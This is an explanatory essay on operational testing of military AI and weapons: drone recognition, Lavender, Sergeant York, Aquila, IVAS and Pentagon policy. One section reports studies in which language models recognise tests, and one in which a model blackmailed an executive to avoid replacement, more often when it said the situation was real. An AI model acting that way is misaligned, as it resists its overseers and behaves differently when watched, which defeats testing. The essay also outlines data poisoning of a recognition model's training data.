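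Patterns that fool a drone's software on a computer often fail on a muddy vehicle seen from a changing angle. But a pattern that still works in these conditions may work against every drone with the same software. A test with a thousand ordinary tanks would probably not include that pattern.

An enemy can also tamper with the training data (*data poisoning*). For example, if developers collect pictures of lorries from social media, the enemy could post thousands of pictures of civilian lorries with a white square on the roof. The program may learn to treat the square as a sign of a civilian lorry, and the enemy can then paint squares on its military lorries. The program will still pass its test if the developers take the test pictures from the same collection.

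### Changes after retraining

A drone retrained on striped military trucks might start to attack striped civilian trucks. Retraining can also cause mistakes in cases that don't resemble the new examples, because it can change all of a learned system's parameters at once. Teaching a program to recognise tanks in snow could make it worse at recognising them in sand, especially if the new training data contain no desert scenes.

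A new version of a system can score higher on average and still make serious mistakes that the old version did not. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 840. The new version may have corrected 90 mistakes and introduced 50 others, and all 50 could be ambulances that it now labels as military trucks. Testers would find these new mistakes by comparing the two versions picture by picture, provided the test included enough ambulances. When the old version was approved, nobody may have thought to include any.

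### Language models that recognise a test

Language models, which Maven now uses to summarise documents and look for patterns in its detections, can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank them correctly about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where it could find a plan to replace it and evidence of an executive's affair. The model used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. The researchers did not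 control which it said, so something else may explain part of the gap. Neither experiment was military, and newer models have since replaced the ones used in both. But military exercises are full of clues that they are not real, such as invented countries and unusually tidy files, so a model's good behaviour in an exercise may be poor evidence of what it will do in a war.

### The Lavender check

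Lavender is the best-known reported case of an army approving a learned targeting system on the basis of a small test. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army approved it for large-scale use. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

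The officers said that reviewers of suspected junior militants then only had to confirm that the target was a man. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli army rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

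The claim that no predictive system exists is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It is harder to establish what reviewers did in practice. The army says its directives require an independent examination, and officers say they skipped it under pressure; both accounts may be true. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

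### What 90 percent leaves out

If the sample contained 300 people and 270 were classified correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 86 to 93 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 errors, and the interval gives a range of about 2,600 to 5,200. A random sample of 300 is a reasonable way to estimate average accuracy.

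These figures are accurate only if the staff could tell who was a militant. They had no membership list to check against, and if they relied on the same phone records and contacts as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. The definition of a militant was also loose. One source told +972 Magazine that the training data included some civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as Hamas operatives. If the staff used the same definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker flagged by Lavender as a correct identification.

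The way Lavender learned made errors harder to measure. According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the lecture used *positive-unlabelled learning*. Developers give the program a group of people already suspected of being militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The program looks for traits that set the first group apart, then searches the second for people who share them. The book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists possible traits, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant and changing phones often. Many civilians also change phones during a war, so this could be an accidental cue that became more common just as the army began to rely on the program.

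The sample also included only people Lavender had marked, so it gave no information about militants the system had missed. Looking for them would take a much larger sample. If 6,000 militants remained among the roughly 2.26 million unmarked residents, a random sample of 300 of those residents would contain, on average, fewer than one militant.

A very low error rate could still produce many false alarms, as with Patriot's alarms over Iraq. If 3,700 of about 2.26 million people were marked by mistake, the error would affect only about one person in 600, but one name in ten on the list would be wrong.

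Errors were probably concentrated in certain groups. The officers said the mistakes included police, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Suppose one such group made up 3 percent of the list and everyone in it was listed by mistake. The sample of 300 would contain about nine of them, easy to overlook among 30 errors, but the full list would contain about 1,100. Checking for women would catch none of the men in these groups.

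The result of the check applied only to the cut-off in use at the time. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a target, and one told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. People just below a cut-off are, if the ratings mean anything, less likely to be militants than those above it. The figures in this table are invented, except for the 90 percent and the total of 37,000:

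| Group | Names | Share correct | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original cut-off | 20,000 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 60% | 6,800 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 76% | 8,800 |

Nobody has reported which cut-off the staff used for the check, so 3,700 could be well below the true number of errors. A new sample from the added names would have shown how much accuracy had fallen.

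Even when the name was correct, the strike could hit the wrong people. The army tracked people by their phones and often bombed them at home, but people in Gaza passed phones to relatives, sold them or lost them. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish where a particular person is. The 90 percent figure also doesn't account for anyone else in the house. Two of the officers said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually.

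Some officers defended the method. One trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another argued that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. The first argument could be right, but that depends on how often officers made mistakes without Lavender, which the investigation doesn't report. The second is weaker, because 200 analysts could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about 23 eight-hour days, and the army could have attacked the people they had already checked in the meantime.

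### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. GAO examined how the Pentagon applies its six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The tenets encourage testing and continued monitoring but are not binding.

GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, some of them for automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

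A team may report no risks because it hasn't looked for any, so the six who reported risks are not necessarily running the worst projects. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because monitoring is how a unit would discover that snow, a new paint scheme or an overnight update had made its software less accurate. But ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. GAO's survey also did not measure the accuracy of any of them.

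The Pentagon office that helps projects follow the tenets could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define who is responsible for what. The Pentagon agreed, but NPR reports that it had made neither change by 22 October. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

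## What formal operational testing finds and what it misses

US law requires an operational test for most major weapons, whereas the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI are not binding. Such a test can reveal many faults that would stay hidden in a field demonstration.

### From plan to report

A test begins with a written plan that sets out the questions and how the testers will answer them. For a reconnaissance drone, one question might be how often its operators find a group of tanks. The plan would specify how many groups to hide and what detection rate is good enough.

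DOT&E reviews the test plans for the systems it oversees, which numbered 173 in September 2025. Among other things, it checks that the test covers the threats and surroundings the system would meet in war, and that the equipment tested matches what the factory will deliver. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 87 test plans and rejected one test plan and one program's master plan. Neither rejected plan provided the resources needed to check the simulations that the evaluation would depend on.

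Next, an ordinary unit learns to use the equipment. When the Army tested the Aquila drone at Fort Hood, Texas, in 1986 and 1987, the crews trained for nearly four weeks with a brigade and an artillery unit. They then spent about a month in a pilot test, which let the testers practise collecting data. Only flights in the following two months counted toward the test results.

During the runs that count toward the results, other troops play the enemy, using whatever aircraft, jammers and camouflage the range can supply. The testers vary the conditions according to the plan. In some tests, the unit repeats the missions with its old equipment to show whether the new equipment is better.

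Observers record every breakdown. A panel later decides which incidents count as failures and whether the equipment or the operator was at fault. The service's test agency then writes an evaluation, and DOT&E writes another from the same data for the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The two evaluations can disagree, as they did about Predator.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an armoured vehicle with two radar-directed guns, meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To field it quickly, the Army built it from proven components and put off much of the testing until after production began. According to GAO testimony, a check in November 1981 showed that the contractor, Ford Aerospace, had not corrected earlier deficiencies as required. The Army still ordered the first 50 guns the following May.

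GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes two tests of the production guns. In the first, a developmental test that ended in May 1985, the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested. The second test, from April to June, was the first attempt to assess the gun on a realistic battlefield. The Army asked whether troops defended by the gun would suffer 27 to 36 percent fewer losses to air attack than troops defended by the Vulcan, an older gun. The testers completed 51 valid 30-minute trials.

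Pentagon officials concluded that the Sergeant York could not deal with Soviet helicopters, which stayed beyond the gun's range and fired at the troops it was protecting. A gun can meet its range specification and still be useless against a helicopter that shoots from farther away. The Sergeant York was also supposed to be available 90 percent of the time, but it was available no more than 64 percent of the time. Army testers estimated that the figure would have been 33 percent if they had counted the time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

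The Army's evaluators disagreed about the same trials. One group thought 51 trials were too few and too varied, gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 chances the gun had to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. Many of those chances were correlated because they shared a crew, a site and an attack plan. A second group dropped the trials in which the aircraft had posed no threat and found that the gun met the Army's criteria. The Army's official position was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon told GAO that this final assessment had used additional and more valid data.

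The new test office found the gun neither effective nor suitable. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger agreed and cancelled the program in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of the 614 guns it wanted. Time put the cost of the battlefield tests at $54 million. Weinberger said cancelling the gun would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985).

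### Seven flights out of 105

Aquila was a small drone that searched for targets out of sight of ground observers and directed artillery at them. The Army had judged it ready for operational testing after development tests in 1986. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reports that it then completed every required task on only seven of 105 flights. The table shows four of those tasks for a mission against a stationary target with ordinary shells:

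| Task | Army's criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch within 60 minutes | 80% | 34% |
| Complete the flight and recovery | 70% | 84% |
| Find a stationary group of vehicles | 30% | 12% |
| Correct the artillery's aim | 85% | 39% |

The criteria were weak. A drone that exactly met all four would complete about 14 percent of such missions (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.85), and nobody had worked out whether that would be enough to help a commander.

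By varying the conditions, the Army got some idea of what was wrong. Operators found 22 percent of stationary vehicles in the open, 11 percent of those hidden with vegetation and 10 percent of those under nets. The radio link was part of the trouble. It resisted jamming but degraded the video. Separate tests of the link and the camera could have missed this.

The scoring rules made a large difference. The Army's test agency raised the number of on-time launches from 36 to 53 by excusing delays that an earlier failure had caused. The artillery figure would have been 78 percent if a volley had counted as a success when any one shell landed within 50 metres, instead of being scored on the average position of its shells.

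Contractor employees also took part in the panel's discussions. One argued that two failed launches should not count as mission failures because backup aircraft were available. The employee did not mention that in one of those cases the crew had tried the backup and it didn't work. The Pentagon denied that the contractor had unduly influenced the scoring.

The test was easier than a war in other ways. The crews flew only by day and in good weather, over terrain less rugged and wooded than central Europe's. An air-defence weapon on the range repeatedly locked onto the drone, but the testers did not adjust the scores for drones that an enemy would have shot down. Almost all these flaws favoured Aquila, so they strengthen the conclusion that it was not ready.

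The Pentagon blamed most of the problems on the troops' inexperience with the Aquila drone. GAO agreed that training would help but thought the equipment was mainly responsible for the worst problems. The Army then planned another test of target detection, with smaller search areas, no camouflage and the drone attached to a piloted aeroplane. The Army could have learned little about the drone from better results under those conditions.

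### The IVAS goggles

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), made by Microsoft, is a pair of goggles that combines night vision with a display of maps, messages and the view from a rifle's sight. The U.S. Army planned to buy 121,500 sets and developed them through a series of soldier trials. The Army's *Soldier feedback shaping new technologies for the Army* called the feedback at the second trial "largely positive". At the third, in October 2020, a platoon leader praised being able to see each squad's location and send messages silently, according to the Army's *Next-generation headset preps Soldiers for future battlefield*.

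That December the Pentagon authorised the Army to buy up to 10,000 sets, provided it corrected problems from the third trial. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed the soldiers without setting a minimum level of acceptance, so no survey result could count as a failure. The audit warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers would not want to use. The Army replied that its existing rules on measuring effectiveness and suitability were sufficient.

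The decisive test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. The Army called it an operational demonstration, but DOT&E had approved the plan and watched the test. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the goggles and one with its current equipment. The soldiers also fired with both sets of equipment on three ranges, by day and night.

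The company did better on its missions with the old equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain or neck strain. More than 80 percent of those affected had symptoms after less than three hours, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft's Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022).

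Three missions are a small sample, and the soldiers had probably practiced much more with their old equipment. That might explain some of the difference in shooting, but it doesn't explain the nausea well. Squads in the second soldier trial had spent over a week with an earlier version, which should have been long enough to reveal symptoms that appear within hours. The 2022 test was more informative mainly because it compared the goggles with the equipment soldiers already had.

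The Army postponed full production until a redesigned version was ready. DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2023 that Microsoft had meanwhile changed the existing versions to improve their reliability and low-light performance.

### Interceptors in silos before their tests

The United States keeps interceptor missiles in Alaska and California to defend against long-range ballistic missiles. Each interceptor carries a *kill vehicle* meant to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. In 2006 GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had fielded its first equipment faster than planned but could not verify how well it worked, because flight tests were late.

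The agency took the same risk with a new kill vehicle, the CE-II. An intercept attempt failed in January 2010. Mostly Missile Defense's *The Real Reasons for the GMD Testing Delays and Problems* (2013) reports that the agency suspended deliveries only after a second attempt failed that December, when ten of the new interceptors were already in their silos. Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors* links the December failure to the unit that measures the kill vehicle's motion.

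In 2012 GAO reported that the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the new interceptor worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. That excluded the cost of refitting interceptors already in service, which GAO thought might be necessary. The original plan had left little opportunity to fix flaws found in testing before the interceptors were delivered. Flight tests were due to continue until 2021, by which time the manufacturer would have delivered most of the kill vehicles, according to SpaceNews.

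The agency argued that it could compensate for unreliable interceptors by firing more of them at each warhead. How well this works depends on why they fail. Suppose that each interceptor works 60 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, four interceptors have a 97 percent chance of stopping a warhead (1 − 0.4⁴). Now suppose that on 20 percent of occasions, conditions trigger a shared design fault that disables all four, and that each interceptor otherwise works 75 percent of the time. A single interceptor still works 60 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.75), but four have only about an 80 percent chance of stopping the warhead. Firing more could not raise the chance above 80 percent, because the shared fault would disable those as well.

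### Few shots, small ranges and simulated enemies

Live shots are expensive, so even a formal test may include very few. Aquila's crews hit their targets with 13 of 17 usable laser-guided shells, which is consistent with a true hit rate from 50 to 93 percent. PAC-3's 2002 operational test included only four flight tests. In 2020 GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had done less testing than it planned over the previous decade.

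Safety rules and limited space also restrict what testers can do. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the shortfalls included range limits, too little data and equipment that differed from what troops would receive. In some tests, the people simulating cyberattacks were not allowed to attack parts of a system's network.

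According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to fly against air-defence systems in tests and has to borrow them from the other services. It needs those aircraft to test how well its systems track and identify what they detect, the task at which Patriot failed in 2003.

The mock enemy in a test is often less capable than a real one. The Navy's supersonic target drone cannot make the evasive manoeuvres or steep dives of some anti-ship missiles, and DOT&E wants more jammers, of more types. Simulation can fill some of these gaps, but recent tests of ships' electronic-warfare equipment had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E says rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them.

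### Which failures a test can catch

| Type of failure | Field demonstration | Operational test | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears with long use | Rarely | Usually, if the test runs as long as a real mission | Endurance tests and maintenance records |
| Depends on surrounding forces | Rarely | In part | Large joint exercises |
| Depends on an opponent who adapts | No | Known countermeasures only | Opponents free to improvise, and reports from the front |
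| Attack on the wrong target | No | In part, if the test includes identification | Planted errors and checks of real records |
| Inputs differ from the training data | By luck | Only in the conditions tested | Separate scores for each condition, and monitoring in use |

Operational testing is best at finding failures that come from long use. If a Patriot battery had run continuously through a 72-hour mission like those at Fort Bragg, its range gate would have shifted by about 495 metres by the end, far more than the 137 metres at which it lost its targets.

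A test can reveal failures that depend on surrounding forces only if it reproduces those forces, such as the neighbouring batteries that may have caused Patriot's false track in 2003.

A realistic opponent exposed the Sergeant York's main weakness by staying out of range. Testers could go further by letting the opposing troops change their tactics after every run and rewarding them for defeating the system. The tests still could not include countermeasures that an enemy has yet to invent.

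What testers ask determines whether a test can reveal attacks on the wrong target. Aquila's original requirements included identifying a target, but under the test criteria operators only had to detect, recognise and locate it, so they could pass without knowing whose tank it was. The IVAS test did better, because soldiers complained that they could not tell friend from foe through the goggles. Neither test covered the databases and commanders' decisions that led to the strike at Minab.

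### AI and autonomous systems

DOT&E acknowledges that it lacks some of what it needs to test AI. Its report for fiscal year 2025 calls for a "credible synthetic range" for autonomous systems, a simulated environment in which testers can run a drone's actual software or onboard computer. It also calls for places where many unmanned systems can operate together safely, with enough radio frequencies available and enough instruments to record what happens. The report says the Pentagon needs people with more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems.

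Written guidance is further along than test equipment. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E finished resolving comments on a manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, technical stage of testing. Testers still need access to the conditions the guidance may call for, such as snow for a drone test.

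Testers also have to measure how well a unit performs with the system. CNAS (2025), a Washington policy institute, warns that technical scores for AI may not correspond directly to performance in operations. A program might recognise 95 percent of vehicles in a set of pictures and still slow a unit down if its false alarms take longer to check than its correct detections save. The comparison at Fort Bragg is a good model because it measured whether the company did its job better.

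A harder problem is that operational tests take too long to repeat after every update. Aquila's test took four months from the first day of training, while the Americans retrained Maven's models overnight in 2022. An operational test can therefore establish how well one version works with its users, but quicker tests have to check each later version against that one.

DOT&E plans to make more use of data from contractors' tests, development and early use, and to build diagnostic tools into software to reveal faults sooner. That suits a learned system, because no single test will include all the conditions it meets. But contractors have an interest in how their failures are classified, as the Aquila panel showed, so DOT&E would need the raw records as well as the scores.

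### Results that come too late

Over the nine fiscal years before 2025, DOT&E rated 53 percent of the systems it could assess as effective and 48 percent as suitable. In fiscal year 2025, it rated four of 11 as effective and three of 13 as suitable. These numbers are too small to establish a decline, and the share of systems that could survive attack rose. But the nine-year record shows that systems often reach operational testing and then fall short.

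Operational test results are most useful before the money is spent. The Sergeant York was in its fourth year of production when the Army first tested it realistically. The contract offered the Army good prices if it ordered more guns by fixed dates, which encouraged officials to keep buying. In 1985 GAO found too little operational testing before production in all the other major weapons it reviewed, including the B-1B bomber. The Predator's test report reached Congress 11 months after the test, just as the armed version was being sent to war.

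Troops may also receive a system before evaluators have enough evidence to judge it. In ten of its 28 system evaluations for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E could not fully judge performance because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

Even an accurate report may not change a decision if it arrives late. Suppose a gun is worth $5 million to an army and costs $7 million to build. A test that showed this before production would be a good reason not to buy it. Once the army has spent $4 million on each gun, finishing one costs only $3 million more, so the same result no longer justifies stopping. A retired general argued this way for the Sergeant York, telling the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Army had already spent most of the money for the third year's guns, so the return on finishing them was very high. Weinberger also weighed the remaining cost, but decided that the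 gun was worth less than that.

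## The case for fielding early and the rules built on it

A test that holds up production also makes troops wait for the equipment. If a new jammer would save one soldier a month, a six-month delay for testing would mean six more deaths, and no inquiry is likely to blame the testers. When a weapon is faulty, its victims can be identified and the failure is investigated, so officials may give too much weight to faults and too little to delay.

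Militaries and manufacturers also learn things in war that they cannot learn on a test range. Skydio built a better drone from what its staff learned in Ukraine, and no test in Arizona could have measured the jamming that later defeated Excalibur. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces can. A buyer who tests for longer may therefore learn mostly how a system would have performed in combat a year earlier.

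The case for fielding early is stronger for software, because developers can often correct it in weeks. The Americans retrained Maven's models overnight in 2022, but no software update could have extended the range of the Sergeant York's guns. If a new version makes fewer mistakes than the old one, holding it back for a test leaves troops with the worse version.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summarized the policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). This works only if faults turn up before they hurt anyone. At Dhahran, a fault that testers had missed became an operational risk for the people in the barracks.

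### Mine-resistant vehicles

The usual example of lives lost to delay is the MRAP, a tall armoured truck whose V-shaped hull deflects the blast of a buried bomb away from the people inside. Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of them in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007. Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marine Corps, argued in 2008 that faster action could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries.

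In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Robert Gates recalls that in April 2007, when he was Defense Secretary, he noticed a newspaper article reporting that no Marines had died in more than 300 bomb attacks on the few MRAPs already in Iraq. This was good evidence. Under the zero-failure rule, if 300 attacks cause no deaths, we can rule out a rate of fatal attacks above about 1 percent, provided that later attacks are similar.

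Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. GAO testified in 2009 that the program had succeeded by using proven technology, setting minimal requirements, and producing, testing and fielding the vehicles at the same time. Gates writes that the program eventually totaled about 27,000 vehicles and cost nearly $40 billion, and that casualty rates in MRAPs were roughly 75 percent lower than in Humvees, the lighter vehicles they replaced.

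The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan dispute the benefit of MRAPs. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), they used military data to study how deaths changed as Army units switched vehicles. Replacing light vehicles with better-armoured ones saved lives in infantry units, at a cost per life saved that they considered acceptable under their preferred estimates. Replacing the better-armoured vehicles with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths. In *Why the MRAP Is Worth the Money* (2012), Lamb and Scudder had already defended the purchase against an earlier version of this argument.

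Gates's figure and the economists' finding could both be right. Gates compares people in one kind of vehicle with people in another, while a unit's total also includes soldiers who died on foot. Commanders with safer vehicles may have sent them down more dangerous roads. Many of the MRAPs also arrived as violence in Iraq was falling, which left fewer deaths to prevent and made any effect harder to detect. The hull almost certainly made a difference to someone driving over a bomb, but the number of lives saved is much less certain than the vehicles' reputation suggests.

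The MRAPs had faults as well. They were top-heavy and could roll over when the edge of a road gave way. They were also too big for much of Afghanistan, so the Pentagon bought a lighter version for use there.

The story is a weaker argument against testing than it first appears, because testing did not cause the two-year delay. Gates blames officials who did not want to spend money on vehicles for wars they expected to be short. The vehicles' main protection also came from the shape of a steel hull. Engineers understood that shape and could check it by setting off explosives under it, but nobody can check a learned system's judgement of targets that way.

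### Weighing a fault against a delay

A simple formula sets out the choice. Testing first is better when:

p × q × L > b × D

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious hidden fault, q is the chance that testing would find it, and L is the loss if nobody finds it before fielding. The benefit of having the system for one month is b, and the delay in months is D. The left side is the average loss that testing would prevent, and the right side is what troops lose by waiting. The formula assumes that engineers can correct a fault within the delay once they know about it.

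In an invented example, with L and b measured in lives, p is 0.2, q is 0.6, L is 40, b is 0.5 and D is 6:

- Loss prevented by testing: 0.2 × 0.6 × 40 = 4.8 lives
- Cost of waiting: 0.5 × 6 = 3 lives

Testing first saves 1.8 lives on average. It stops being worthwhile if the delay exceeds 9.6 months or the test has less than a 37.5 percent chance of finding the fault. So a slow test that leaves out important conditions can be worse than no test.

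The longest test is not always the best one either. This table keeps the same invented system and changes only the test:

| Test | q | Delay (months) | Loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short demonstration | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Test aimed at likely faults | 0.4 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Full operational test | 0.6 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Nobody knows the values of p and q, and officials who want to field a system can always choose low ones. The test office's record is a useful check on those choices. Of the systems it assessed, the office found only about half effective. A system can fall short without having a dangerous hidden fault, but the record makes it hard to argue that p is usually close to zero.

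The argument for quick software updates is that they reduce L. Suppose troops would notice the fault soon after fielding and developers would correct it within weeks, reducing the expected loss from 40 lives to 10. Testing would then prevent the loss of only 1.2 lives but lead to the loss of three, and the army should field the system at once. This works only if somebody notices the fault. Predator's crews could see ice on a wing, but officers working through Lavender's list had no comparable sign that a name was wrong, so the ability to send an update overnight would not have helped.

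L also depends on what the system does. A small drone that crashes kills no pilot, and CNAS argues that the Pentagon's test safety rules should reflect this difference between crewed and uncrewed systems. L is much higher if the same drone picks the wrong target.

### Starting with a few units

A limited first release reduces L because fewer people are exposed to the fault. If a tenth of the units in the example get the system, L might fall from 40 to 4. But if the benefit also falls to a tenth, the two sides become 0.48 and 0.3, and testing first is still better.

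The answer changes if the army can field the system first with the most endangered units. Suppose the tenth in the greatest danger would receive two-fifths of the benefit, so that b is 0.2 for them. Waiting would lead to 1.2 deaths (0.2 × 6), while testing would prevent only 0.48, so these units should get the system immediately. For the rest, L is 36 and b is 0.3. They should wait, because testing would prevent 4.32 deaths and waiting would lead to 1.8.

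The first units may also find the fault before the rest get the system, if someone records what goes wrong. But they are unlikely to find faults that appear only when many units are in use, such as interference between neighbouring Patriot batteries. L may also fall proportionally much less than the number of units, because one strike on a school can kill more than 100 people, however few units have the software.

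### Who pays for a mistake

The formula adds up everyone's losses, but the people who gain from early fielding are often not the people who die if it goes wrong. A soldier in an MRAP both gains the hull's protection and bears the risk of a rollover, but with a targeting tool, the attacking side gains speed while civilians near the target bear most of the risk of an error. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was trying to protect itself, and it killed two British airmen.

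This can reverse the decision. If 30 of the 40 deaths in the example would be of civilians or allies, and a commander counts only the other ten, the left side falls from 4.8 to 1.2 and fielding at once looks right. US senator Gallego (2026) raised part of this problem in a June letter to Hegseth. He warned that rushed changes to the rules on autonomous weapons could endanger American troops, allies and partners, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing.

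Testers have the opposite bias. They have a reason to ask for another test, because they may get the blame if a weapon fails but not if soldiers die waiting for one that works.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not define that phrase.

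A group of senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. After any change to the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the process, but no major new limits.

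The review leaves out two kinds of system that have already killed the wrong people. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them. This exemption seems to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode at a fixed site. Tools like Maven are also left out because they suggest targets but do not fire at them, so they do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

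The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Unlike the directive, it includes AI-enabled systems that are not weapons. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, still listed it as policy in slides from June 2025. It is unclear whether the manual remains in force, because Hegseth has since ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with a new strategy.

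### The 2026 orders

Hegseth set out that strategy in a memo on 9 January 2026 from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing (Department of War, 2026). A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez), Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", which amounts to saying that b × D is large.

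The Board's waiver power appears to extend to Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101, because both are department policy. The Board cannot waive the initial operational test that the law requires for major weapons. But new software programs are exempt from that test, so an AI tool may reach troops without any operational test that the Board cannot waive. However, the Institute for Law & AI reports that Congress required the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to create a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses.

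The memo also directs the Pentagon's AI office to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The same 30 days apply whether a model summarises maintenance reports or helps staff approve targets. That may be plenty of time for the maintenance model, since testers could run thousands of automated checks and a mistake would usually do little harm. But it is too short for a full operational test of whether staff using the new model approve more wrong targets.

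Hegseth's memo calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years", and bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. The seven leading projects also had to show their work to officials every month and have users demonstrate it within six months. The funding measures are close to military utility and would reward a popular tool whose errors nobody counts, a weakness that Predator's admirers would recognise. GAO found in October that some AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

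President Trump's orders of 5 June 2026 give testing more weight. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to speed up their use of AI but also to put in place "rigorous" measures for testing it. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. That standard is demanding for a system trained only on desert data. The memorandum also bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would give testers a chance to examine each update.

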